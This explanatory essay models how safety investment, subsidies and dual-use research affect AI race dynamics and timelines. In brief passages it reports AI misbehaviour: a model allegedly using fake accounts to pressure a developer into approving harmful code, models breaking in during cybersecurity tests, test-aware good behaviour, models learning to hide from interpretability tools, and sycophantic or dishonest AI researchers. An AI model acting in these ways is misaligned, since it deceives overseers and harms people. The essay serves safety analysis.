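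Subsidising one developer can lower risk if the subsidy is so large that its rivals can't compete, because the developer can then concentrate on safety. This result assumes that performance has no value beyond winning. Smaller subsidies can raise risk. When safety becomes much harder as performance rises (a high θ), halving the leader's price for computing power is safer than halving the laggard's, because it widens the gap between them and relieves the pressure on the leader. But in the paper's example of a high θ, giving no subsidy is safer than doing either.

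Funding the most cautious developer isn't reliably safer either. Jensen and colleagues find that it usually helps if the rival thinks safety is almost trivial, but often does harm if the rival is only slightly less cautious. The rival may cut corners to catch up, whereas the cautious developer would have cut fewer if the rival had received the money instead. The researchers found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of inputs, and haven't proved that they always hold.

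Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it rewards safety directly.

### Safety work that triggers deployment

Compensation can also be a single decision to deploy an AI that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will deploy at a risk that is too high for everyone else.

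Suppose a successful deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole, and a disaster is worth −90 to the developer and −1,980 to society. The developer gains from deploying if the risk is below 10 percent, while society gains only if it is below 1 percent.

| Risk if deployed | Does the developer deploy? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | −80 |
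| 0.5% | Yes | +10 |

Research that cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent makes society worse off by 80, but research that then cuts it to 0.5 percent makes society better off by 90. A funder who can pay for the whole reduction should do so, while one who can pay for only the first part should also ask who will decide about deployment.

The same problem can arise before deployment, because an AI that is capable enough may be dangerous during training. Guest and colleagues also warn that safety work can make an AI look safer than it is, so a developer may enter the valley wrongly believing that the danger has passed. They point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public in 2023. Existing methods could probably have hidden its faults, but the failure did little damage and made more people aware that such methods might not work on stronger AI.

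### Evidence of risk compensation

Compensation is only partial in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, unlike in the illustrative contest, where it is complete. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the laboratories do not change how they allocate computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. For productivity gains of 25 to 100 percent, Gan finds that faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

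These figures depend on the assumptions of the 18-month scenario. Because Gan holds each laboratory's safety share fixed, they also omit crowding out, in which developers do less safety work because others are doing more.

Faster development after a safety discovery would be weak evidence of compensation. In Gan's model, laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because waiting then gains them less safety. Ordinary progress in capability would also look like faster development.

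Studies of other risks give mixed results. According to *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many studies in other areas have found little or no compensation. The evidence for compensation is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. This supports the idea that competition and distance from a ceiling both matter.

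The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives a rough test with people. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent and 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent. A winner who played at these average rates would have about a 51 percent chance of a setback (0.9 × 56.4) in the first group and a 6.4 percent chance in the second. If the second group had played like the first, that 6.4 percent would have been 5.6 percent, so the riskier play cancelled only about 2 percent of the reduction in risk. But riskier play could not have cancelled much of the reduction in this game, because even a player in the second group who always chose Unsafe faced at most a 10 percent risk.

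Release decisions would provide better evidence about AI developers. Compensation would be likely if, after adopting a new safeguard, a developer released a model it had been withholding, gave its models more autonomy or shortened its testing, while its own estimate of the remaining risk stayed about the same. Records of what it had planned to release without the safeguard would make the case much stronger, as would a comparison with developers who adopted the safeguard later. Researchers would need to follow developers for a long time, because a developer may take years to make use of a safety improvement.

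The essay suggests training language models on human ratings as a possible example. This training made the models more reliable, which may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones. Nobody has shown how large this effect was.

A commenter on the essay doubted that compensation matters much yet, because developers show little restraint to begin with. The author agreed but expected this to change if AI came to offer enormous benefits at a large risk. Policies that persuade developers to slow down would also create more restraint that safety improvements could then reduce.

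### Policies that keep the gain

A standard can prevent compensation, depending on what it limits. In the contest with free performance, suppose a regulator limits each developer to a performance of 5. When a breakthrough doubles A from 10 to 20, the risk falls from 63 to 39 percent, with no compensation to offset the gain. If the regulator instead limits the total risk to 39 percent, each developer chooses 2.5 before the breakthrough and 5 after it, and the risk stays at 39 percent. The risk limit keeps the risk lower before the breakthrough, but the regulator has to tighten it as methods improve for later breakthroughs to reduce the risk.

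Liability lowers the risk, but developers still offset gains in safety by raising performance. If a disaster costs each developer as much as the prize is worth, the risk in the example is 28 percent instead of 63 percent. It stays at 28 percent after A doubles, because the developers again double their performance. Liability can help more in the dangerous valley, where it lowers the maximum risk at which deployment is profitable. In the valley example, a developer bearing society's full loss of 1,980 would deploy only if the risk were below about 0.5 percent.

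Sharing safety methods works best together with a limit on performance. Suppose only one developer has the method that doubles A. Without a limit, the total risk is 63 percent whether or not the developer shares the method, and keeping the method secret raises the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 59 percent. With performance limited to 5, sharing the method lowers the risk from 53 to 39 percent.

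Guest and colleagues recommend licences that let a regulator block deployments too dangerous for society, and strong security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model and deploying it themselves. They also recommend that developers keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model after release, in case it proves less safe than they expected.

Funders can also choose research that developers are less likely to offset. *Notes on risk compensation* favours work that makes moderately capable AI safer but does less for the more dangerous systems that developers are holding back. It also favours testing that corrects overconfidence, since a developer has reason to be more careful if it learns that its AI is more dangerous than it thought. The commenter added that much technical safety research already has this effect because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes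 it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will go ahead while the others wait.

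## When research that advances both safety and capability reduces risk

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so it brings dangerous AI closer no matter how developers respond to it. For example, a method for seeing what happens inside a model can help researchers both find bad goals in it and design a stronger model. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further and argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until advanced AI.

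### The basic test

Suppose the field of safety research produces E units of work a year. A project adds a units of its own but brings dangerous AI forward by τ years. The stock of safety research on the day that AI arrives then changes by

a − E × τ.

The project helps if a is larger than E × τ, the work that others would have done in the lost time.

If the field produces 1,000 units a year, it produces about 2.7 a day. A project that adds 20 units breaks even if it brings AI forward by just over a week. It passes the test if it brings AI forward by one day, but fails if it brings AI forward by ten days, because the field would have produced about 27 units in that time.

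E should be the field's output shortly before AI arrives, because those are the days lost when AI arrives sooner. If the field grows by 25 percent a year and AI is five years away, each lost day would have produced about 8.4 units, and the same project breaks even if it brings AI forward by about 2.4 days.

Researchers often defend such a project by saying that it advances safety more than capability. That doesn't settle the matter. Let c be the project's capability work and C the yearly output of all capability research, in the same units. Then τ is c / C, and the test becomes

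a / c > E / C.

A project that advances both safety and capability reduces risk only if its ratio of safety to capability research is higher than the world's. If the world produces 100,000 units of capability research and 1,000 units of safety research a year, the project needs more than one unit of safety for every 100 units of capability. But if the project removes a bottleneck, so that each unit of its capability research speeds up AI as much as 500 ordinary units, it needs more than five units of safety for each unit of capability. A project that produces two units of safety for each unit of capability would reduce risk in the first case but not in the second.

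*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* gives a reason to expect something closer to the second case. It estimates, very roughly, that 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment, but few of the 300,000 work on problems that matter for superintelligence. The essay's guess is that a safety researcher working on a topic such as making AI reliable in unusual situations is effectively one of about ten.

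A year's work by one of 300,000 people brings AI forward by less than two minutes. A year's work by one of ten people on a topic advances it by 37 days, and if that topic alone were holding AI back, the 300 alignment researchers would lose 30 researcher-years of work. The truth is probably far from both extremes, but a range this wide makes confident claims about τ hard to believe.

### Replacement, adoption and other dangers

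A safety method matters less if somebody else would have found it before dangerous AI arrived, and a capability gain does less harm if a company was about to make it anyway. The benefit of the safety method also depends on whether the developer of the first dangerous AI uses it.

| Project that adds 20 units | Safety work gained | Safety work lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings AI forward by one day | 20 | 2.7 | +17.3 |
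| Brings AI forward by ten days | 20 | 27.4 | −7.4 |
| Ten days, but AI would have come eight days sooner anyway | 20 | 5.5 | +14.5 |
| One day, but others would have done 90% of the safety work | 2 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Three days, with a one-in-three chance that the developer uses the method | 6.7 | 8.2 | −1.6 |

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that unless governments enforce safety standards, cautious laboratories will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them, pull ahead and attract the investment. The essay concedes that its weakest premise may be that caution slows a laboratory down.

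A capability gain can help reduce risk, because developers adopt safety methods that make their products better. Suppose a safety method makes AI more useful, so that everyone adopts it, but also brings AI forward by four days. Adoption adds 20 units and the earlier arrival removes 11, for a net gain of 9. A method with no capability gain and only a one-in-four chance of being adopted adds 5. This argument is weaker if the added usefulness also leads developers to take more risk.

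Bringing AI forward might also end other dangers sooner. In the earlier example, the research required lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000,000 units. Suppose AI would end other dangers that carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. If researchers have done 10,000 units, another year of work raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, ten times the risk of waiting. Once they have done about 108,000 units, another year adds less than 0.1 percentage points, and bringing AI forward becomes beneficial.

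*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also argues that alignment research has diminishing returns, so its yearly gain eventually falls below the yearly risk that somebody creates another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The paper argues that AI is probably the largest step risk, so another year's delay might still reduce total risk, but a delay of centuries probably would not.

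### Soares's objection: some research can't go faster

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that safety work is not all interchangeable. Some research is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, while parallel research goes faster with more people. The basic test does not account for this difference.

In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks that adding people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of parallel work.

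The result depends on the exact numbers. In this model, losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If it would arrive in 30 years, the serial work finishes despite the loss, and if it would arrive in 20, the work wouldn't finish even without the loss.

A less brittle version treats the length of the serial work as unknown, for instance as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 years. Losing two of 26 years then lowers the chance of finishing it from 52 to 48 percent. If the project raises the chance of finishing the parallel work from 50 to 90 percent, and the two outcomes are independent, the overall chance of success rises from 26 to 43 percent. If the project raises the chance of finishing the parallel work only from 95 to 100 percent, the overall chance falls from 49 to 48 percent.

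So the dispute is about which kind of work is likely to be late, and Soares thinks it is serial work. He points to general relativity, which took years of one person's thought, and to fields that needed a new generation of researchers to replace slightly wrong concepts. He considers observing how current models behave to be mostly parallel work, and developing a theory of how minds pursue goals to be mostly serial. He therefore looks more favourably on theoretical research, even when it might advance capability. He also expects theoretical researchers to be more careful about what they publish.

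Soares imagines a capability researcher who argues that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so building one sooner and then pausing would help. The researcher grants that few calendar years might remain by then, but says many more talented people would be working on the problem, with money and attention to support them. Soares doubts there would be much of a pause, because several groups would make the same discoveries and security is poor. Even if he is wrong about that, he argues, the new researchers would add parallel work, and the serial work would still be unfinished.

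In other replies, one commenter noted that engineering has sped up enormously in wartime, and another answered that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem. One suggested that, even without a complete theory, methods good enough for today's AI could help align the next generation, and so on. Another asked whether capability research also has a serial part. If it does, a project that contributes only to the parallel part may not bring AI forward at all. This seems an important gap in the model, because τ is small for any project that speeds up work that isn't a bottleneck for AI.

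### How AI researchers change the supply of serial time

If AGI is only a few years away, human researchers can't finish a 25-year chain of work in time. AI researchers might, because they could think faster. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AI as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of serial thought takes ten months. If a tenth of the chain must still run at human speed, for example because people have to check results, the whole chain takes three years and three months.

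A 24-day pause after such AI exists could then supply as much serial thought as two years lost beforehand. That makes Soares's objection much weaker, provided that the AI does the work honestly and well and that the pause happens. But capability research would speed up too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Redwood Research expects safety work to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capability work does. Both could be right, because how easily people can check the work is a separate question from whether thinking or computing power limits it.

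Redwood Research guesses that trustworthy AI researchers with about a month's lead over competitors would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. A month gives them only about two and a half years of serial thought, so the guess can be right only if the remaining chain is much shorter than in Soares's example or the AI can gain more time, such as through agreements with rivals. Redwood also warns that handing safety work over to AI in a hurry would be very risky.

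Its writers, Ryan Greenblatt and Stastny, propose speeding up the particular abilities that safety research needs, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions. The aim is to automate safety research earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. Let x be how much earlier AI can automate safety research, and y how much earlier dangerous AI arrives. If people produce 1,000 units a year until automation and AI produces 10,000 a year afterwards, the stock changes by

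10,000 × (x − y) − 1,000 × x.

When x is six months and y is three, the project adds 2,000 units. If x stays at six months, the project breaks even when y is 5.4 months. If both dates move by six months, it loses 500 units.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives reason to doubt that the two dates can move so separately, because poor conceptual reasoning and unreliable work on tasks without a checkable answer also hold back capability research. The essay gives the example of asking models to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. It also argues that some efforts, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify one, mainly need calendar time and would lose y months.

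Trust may be an even larger obstacle. If the AI is so sycophantic or dishonest that only a tenth of its output is useful, the 10,000 units become 1,000, and the project that added 2,000 units loses 250 instead. The essay therefore argues for direct work on alignment. It describes the proposal as an unnecessary gamble but doesn't claim to know that it would do harm.

Wei Dai has suggested making AI better at strategy, because it might then recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. If that worked, τ would be negative. Dai acknowledges that the same skill would help a misaligned AI take over.

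### Measuring the balance between safety and capability

Few researchers can estimate how many days sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers instead measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They call an unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality", and they want safety research to improve the ratio of safety to capability. They say more cautious researchers should try to avoid general capability gains altogether.

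One example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a model encounters something unfamiliar. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. But some methods improve detection with almost no change in accuracy. Similarly, someone who wants truthful AI can work on honesty and on how well a model judges its own certainty, and leave improvements in its general accuracy to others.

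A project can improve the ratio of safety to capability research and still fail the basic test. Suppose past research amounts to 5,000 units of safety and 1,000,000 of capability, a ratio of 0.5 percent, while current research produces 1,000 and 100,000 units a year, a ratio of 1 percent. A project that adds 7 units of safety and 1,000 of capability raises the overall ratio slightly. But it also brings AI forward by a hundredth of a year, which loses 10 units of safety work, more than the 7 it adds.

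The stricter advice avoids this problem, because a project that adds safety knowledge and no capability passes regardless of the field's output. But the advice also rules out some good projects. A project that adds 200 units of safety knowledge and brings AI forward by five days is worth far more than one that adds 20 units and doesn't affect timing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers don't have to advance capability to study future problems, because many neglected problems don't require it and other people will advance capability anyway. This argument is persuasive for a researcher choosing among many topics, but less persuasive for a topic that can only be studied with stronger models.

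They also wrote a questionnaire that asks researchers how their own work might speed up general capability. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal activity, includes its answers and notes that the method only nudges the model's behaviour, leaving the underlying model unchanged. That is reasonable as an account of direct effects, but it doesn't cover what other people might build with the same knowledge. The safety measure also needs to be chosen carefully, since *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends measures that don't automatically rise with capability.

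### The dispute over training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it for language models as a first step towards alignment, and companies then used it in commercial products. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it as an example of a capabilities externality, since people tend to prefer answers from smarter models.

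Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, has defended that research. He argued that more ambitious alignment methods build on it, that companies would have adopted it eventually, and that simpler training worked nearly as well for their purposes. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

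A critic replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for capability as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered more than RLHF. He added that if people credited every such event with an effect that large, the total would be many times the actual growth in investment.

Christiano's estimate is of the effect of his own work, allowing for what others would have done, while the critic's is mostly of the effect of a product. In the example field, three days are worth about 8 units of safety work and three months about 250, so the answer depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

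They would also have to agree on how much safety the method added. *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that RLHF helps a great deal with the alignment companies need to sell AI, but much less with the alignment that would keep a superintelligence from killing everyone. If so, RLHF's capability gain is large relative to the safety that counts in the test.

### Publishing interpretability research

*Interpretability externalities case study* describes a case in which interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, led to capability work. Anthropic's research on how language models learn from their context helped inspire H3, a 2022 design for handling long texts with less computation. With the standard design, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. With H3, it grows only slightly faster than the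 length. A later design, Hyena, built on H3.

In the discussion, one commenter said that no capability gain of this kind had yet lasted as models grew larger. Another feared that most discoveries would be used to advance capability, because capability work is easier and more people do it, and recommended studying models' values in particular. A third replied that one more way to improve capability may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable.

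*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that studying attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements. It counts this in favour of interpretability research and calls for more work in which analysis leads to better models. Someone applying the basic test would count the same improvements as a possible loss.

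A newer dispute is over using interpretability tools to guide what models learn, which Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed in February 2026. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the worry that a model trained against a tool learns to hide from it. Goodfire's method selects parts of each training update instead of penalizing bad thoughts that a detector finds, and the paper leaves open whether this avoids the problem. If it doesn't, the project could reduce safety knowledge as well as the time available to gain it.

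Secrecy would limit the capability gain, but it would also slow safety research. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* advises publishing in most cases because secrets quickly lose their value. It also advises avoiding projects whose results would be too dangerous to share. Researchers can also show a risky result to a small group first, since they can't withdraw it once it is public.

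An agreement on the pace of AI would make it safer to share safety research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China limit the speed of development and publish their training methods and safety techniques. If the limit holds, publication can't make AI arrive sooner, so τ is close to zero and sharing safety research has little downside. But if the agreement fails, everyone already has the published capability research.

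### A checklist for judging a project

1. How much safety knowledge will the project add that nobody else would have produced before dangerous AI arrives?
2. Who else would want to use the results, and for what? If the answer is every AI company, assume a capability gain until there is evidence against it.
3. Does the project speed up something that AI progress is waiting for? A large gain elsewhere may not change the date.
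4. How much safety work will the field, including any AI researchers, be doing each day just before that date?
5. Would the lost time come from serial research, or from political work that needs calendar time?
6. Is the developer most likely to build dangerous AI first also likely to use the method?
7. Could a narrower version keep most of the safety gain with less effect on capability?
8. What result would make the researchers stop, or share their findings with fewer people? They should decide before they start.
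9. Does the project still pass if it brings AI forward by ten times as much as expected?

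## Estimating how fast safety and capability efforts grow

Many of the examples so far used invented figures, such as a field that produces 1,000 units of safety research a year. To apply a race model to the real world, a modeller has to estimate how fast safety and capability work are growing. The published figures measure inputs (people, money and computing power), outputs (papers, methods and benchmark scores) or effect (the amount of risk the work removes), and the models differ in which of these they need.

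| Kind of model | What it needs to know about safety | What it needs to know about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Growth of research output | Arrival date |
| Launch timing | Share of the remaining risk removed each year (effect) | Risk of a launch today |
| Allocation | How far a month of research lowers the hazard (effect) | How research speed responds to computing power |
| Rivalry | How fast the safety threshold rises (effect) | Full speed, and the size of the leader's lead |
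| Linked progress | Yearly output | Yearly output, in the same units |

Inputs are the easiest to measure, but none of these models can use a safety input directly. The modeller has to convert it into output or effect, and most of the uncertainty comes from that conversion.

### How fast capability is growing

The most convenient single measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models don't all have to take the same tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues.

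In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the frontier at 161 points on the index, rising by 15 points a year. By November, Epoch AI had recorded a score of 174. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points, so a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the resources behind it. A gain of 15 points on top of 161 therefore doesn't mean growth of 9 percent.

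The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the speedup in April 2024.

Computing power is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The leading laboratories may not be able to keep expanding so fast, because their computing power can outgrow the world total only until they use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

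Counting chips also doesn't account for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would let a developer reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

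Kaplan's post also discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to do useful work. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that difference is about a year and a half of progress, which a limit on loss would miss. Such a limit would also encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

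All public measures lag behind the laboratories' best systems. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model. If the danger comes from systems used inside a laboratory, a modeller who relies on public scores will set the deadline too late.

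### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

In autumn 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

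Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power for experiments makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to give them more computing power, which explains part of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

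If Tadepalli is right, AI assistants will speed up safety research less than capability research unless safety research also gets more computing power.

### When advanced AI might arrive

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though their methods give different dates. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

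| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

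The five methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one the project now infers from METR. Modellers should therefore use a wider range of dates than the table gives.

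The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are a suitable baseline for testing a pause. If they already allowed for a pause, adding one to the model would count its effect twice.

The project's August update has a simpler model that makes it easy to see which inputs matter. It forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If AI now multiplies programmers' speed by u, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then reaching a 20-fold speed-up takes

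d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs, a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, give 21 months to reach the 20-fold target. If the current speed-up were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported, it would take 13 months. If it were 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit, it would take 33 months. Raising the target to 32-fold adds less than 4 months. Uncertainty about what AI can do today therefore moves the date far more than uncertainty about what full automation requires. Uncertainty about today's abilities may also grow, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

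### How much effort goes into safety

Estimates of safety effort differ mainly because people count different things. The rough figure of 300 alignment researchers, mentioned in connection with dual-use research, covers a narrow field. Cook and Corlouer's figures imply that one community of donors spent at most about $120 million on AI risk in 2022, which excludes what laboratories spend on their own safety teams. The two figures therefore can't be combined to calculate spending per researcher or a growth rate.

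Anthropic has published a more precise estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

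One week of data from one company can't show a trend, and that week may not be typical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company expects its figures would change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

The 6 percent is a share of research, not of all computing power. Gan cites accounts in which one frontier laboratory put at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power toward uses other than serving paying customers. If research received 73 percent of Anthropic's computing power, safety would get about 4.4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent Gan's baseline assumes.

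Targets for safety spending use still other denominators. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Computing power grows so fast that a fifth of the 2023 stock would be a much smaller share of the total by the end. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than alignment.

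The definition of safety research can change the figure just as much. Larsen and Dean would classify research as capability work if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. If half of Anthropic's safety work also improved capability, this rule would cut its safety share from 6 to 3 percent, or about 1 unit of safety research for every 32 of other research. A company could also double its reported safety share by relabelling reliability work as safety. To make this harder, Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects.

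### Why safety scores can mislead

Measuring outputs seems better than measuring inputs, because an hour of work may achieve nothing. But a count of papers gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, and benchmark scores may not measure safety separately from capability.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined this second problem. It summarised each model's general capability in one number, based on scores on standard tests, and calculated how closely that number correlated with scores on various safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of these benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, so developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more. The models and benchmarks are now old, but the check still works for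 new ones.

This mistake hides the gap that a race model is meant to measure. If safety scores rise because capability rises, safety will always appear to be keeping up. A modeller can correct for this by predicting each AI model's safety score from its capability and counting only the part of the score that capability doesn't predict. Suppose scores rose by 12 points in a year, and the pattern among older AI models predicts a 9-point rise from the gain in capability. Only the other 3 points are then evidence of better safety methods.

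Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or test awareness. Improved training would mean that safety knowledge has grown, whereas test awareness would mean that the test has become less informative.

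### Whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models

Even an accurate measure of today's risk doesn't show how much safety knowledge exists. In Gan's formula, the state risk is h(F) × e^(−S). It can be low because AI is still too weak to do much harm (a small h(F)) or because safety methods work well (a large S). If capability growth then multiplies h(F) by 50 while S stays the same, the state risk rises 50-fold. A world where risk is low because AI is weak therefore still needs much more safety research than one where risk is low because safety methods work well.

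METR's findings fit the first explanation better. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the catastrophic risk from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

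A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the risk from AI that automates AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it may not stay low for long.

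Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Its safety case therefore depends on knowledge carrying over from one model to the next, and the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents developed on small models also worked on somewhat larger ones. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributed several break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already reported both problems in earlier models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them from later ones. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards,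 and Anthropic also blamed its own security, so the incidents don't show that its whole set of protections failed to carry over to the later models.

These cases are too few to show how fast safety knowledge loses value. A modeller should try the full range of assumptions, from all existing knowledge carrying over to none of it.

### A procedure, worked on Anthropic's figures

Suppose a laboratory that wants more safety research done before advanced AI arrives can either double its safety effort or delay the arrival by six months. Using the deadline model, it can work out in five steps which option adds more research.

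1. Choose a definition of safety work and keep to it.
2. Calculate how fast safety and capability inputs grow, and the ratio between them.
3. Correct for the quality of the inputs, including labour done by AI.
4. Run the model over a range of values for each uncertain input.
5. Report which inputs change the conclusion.

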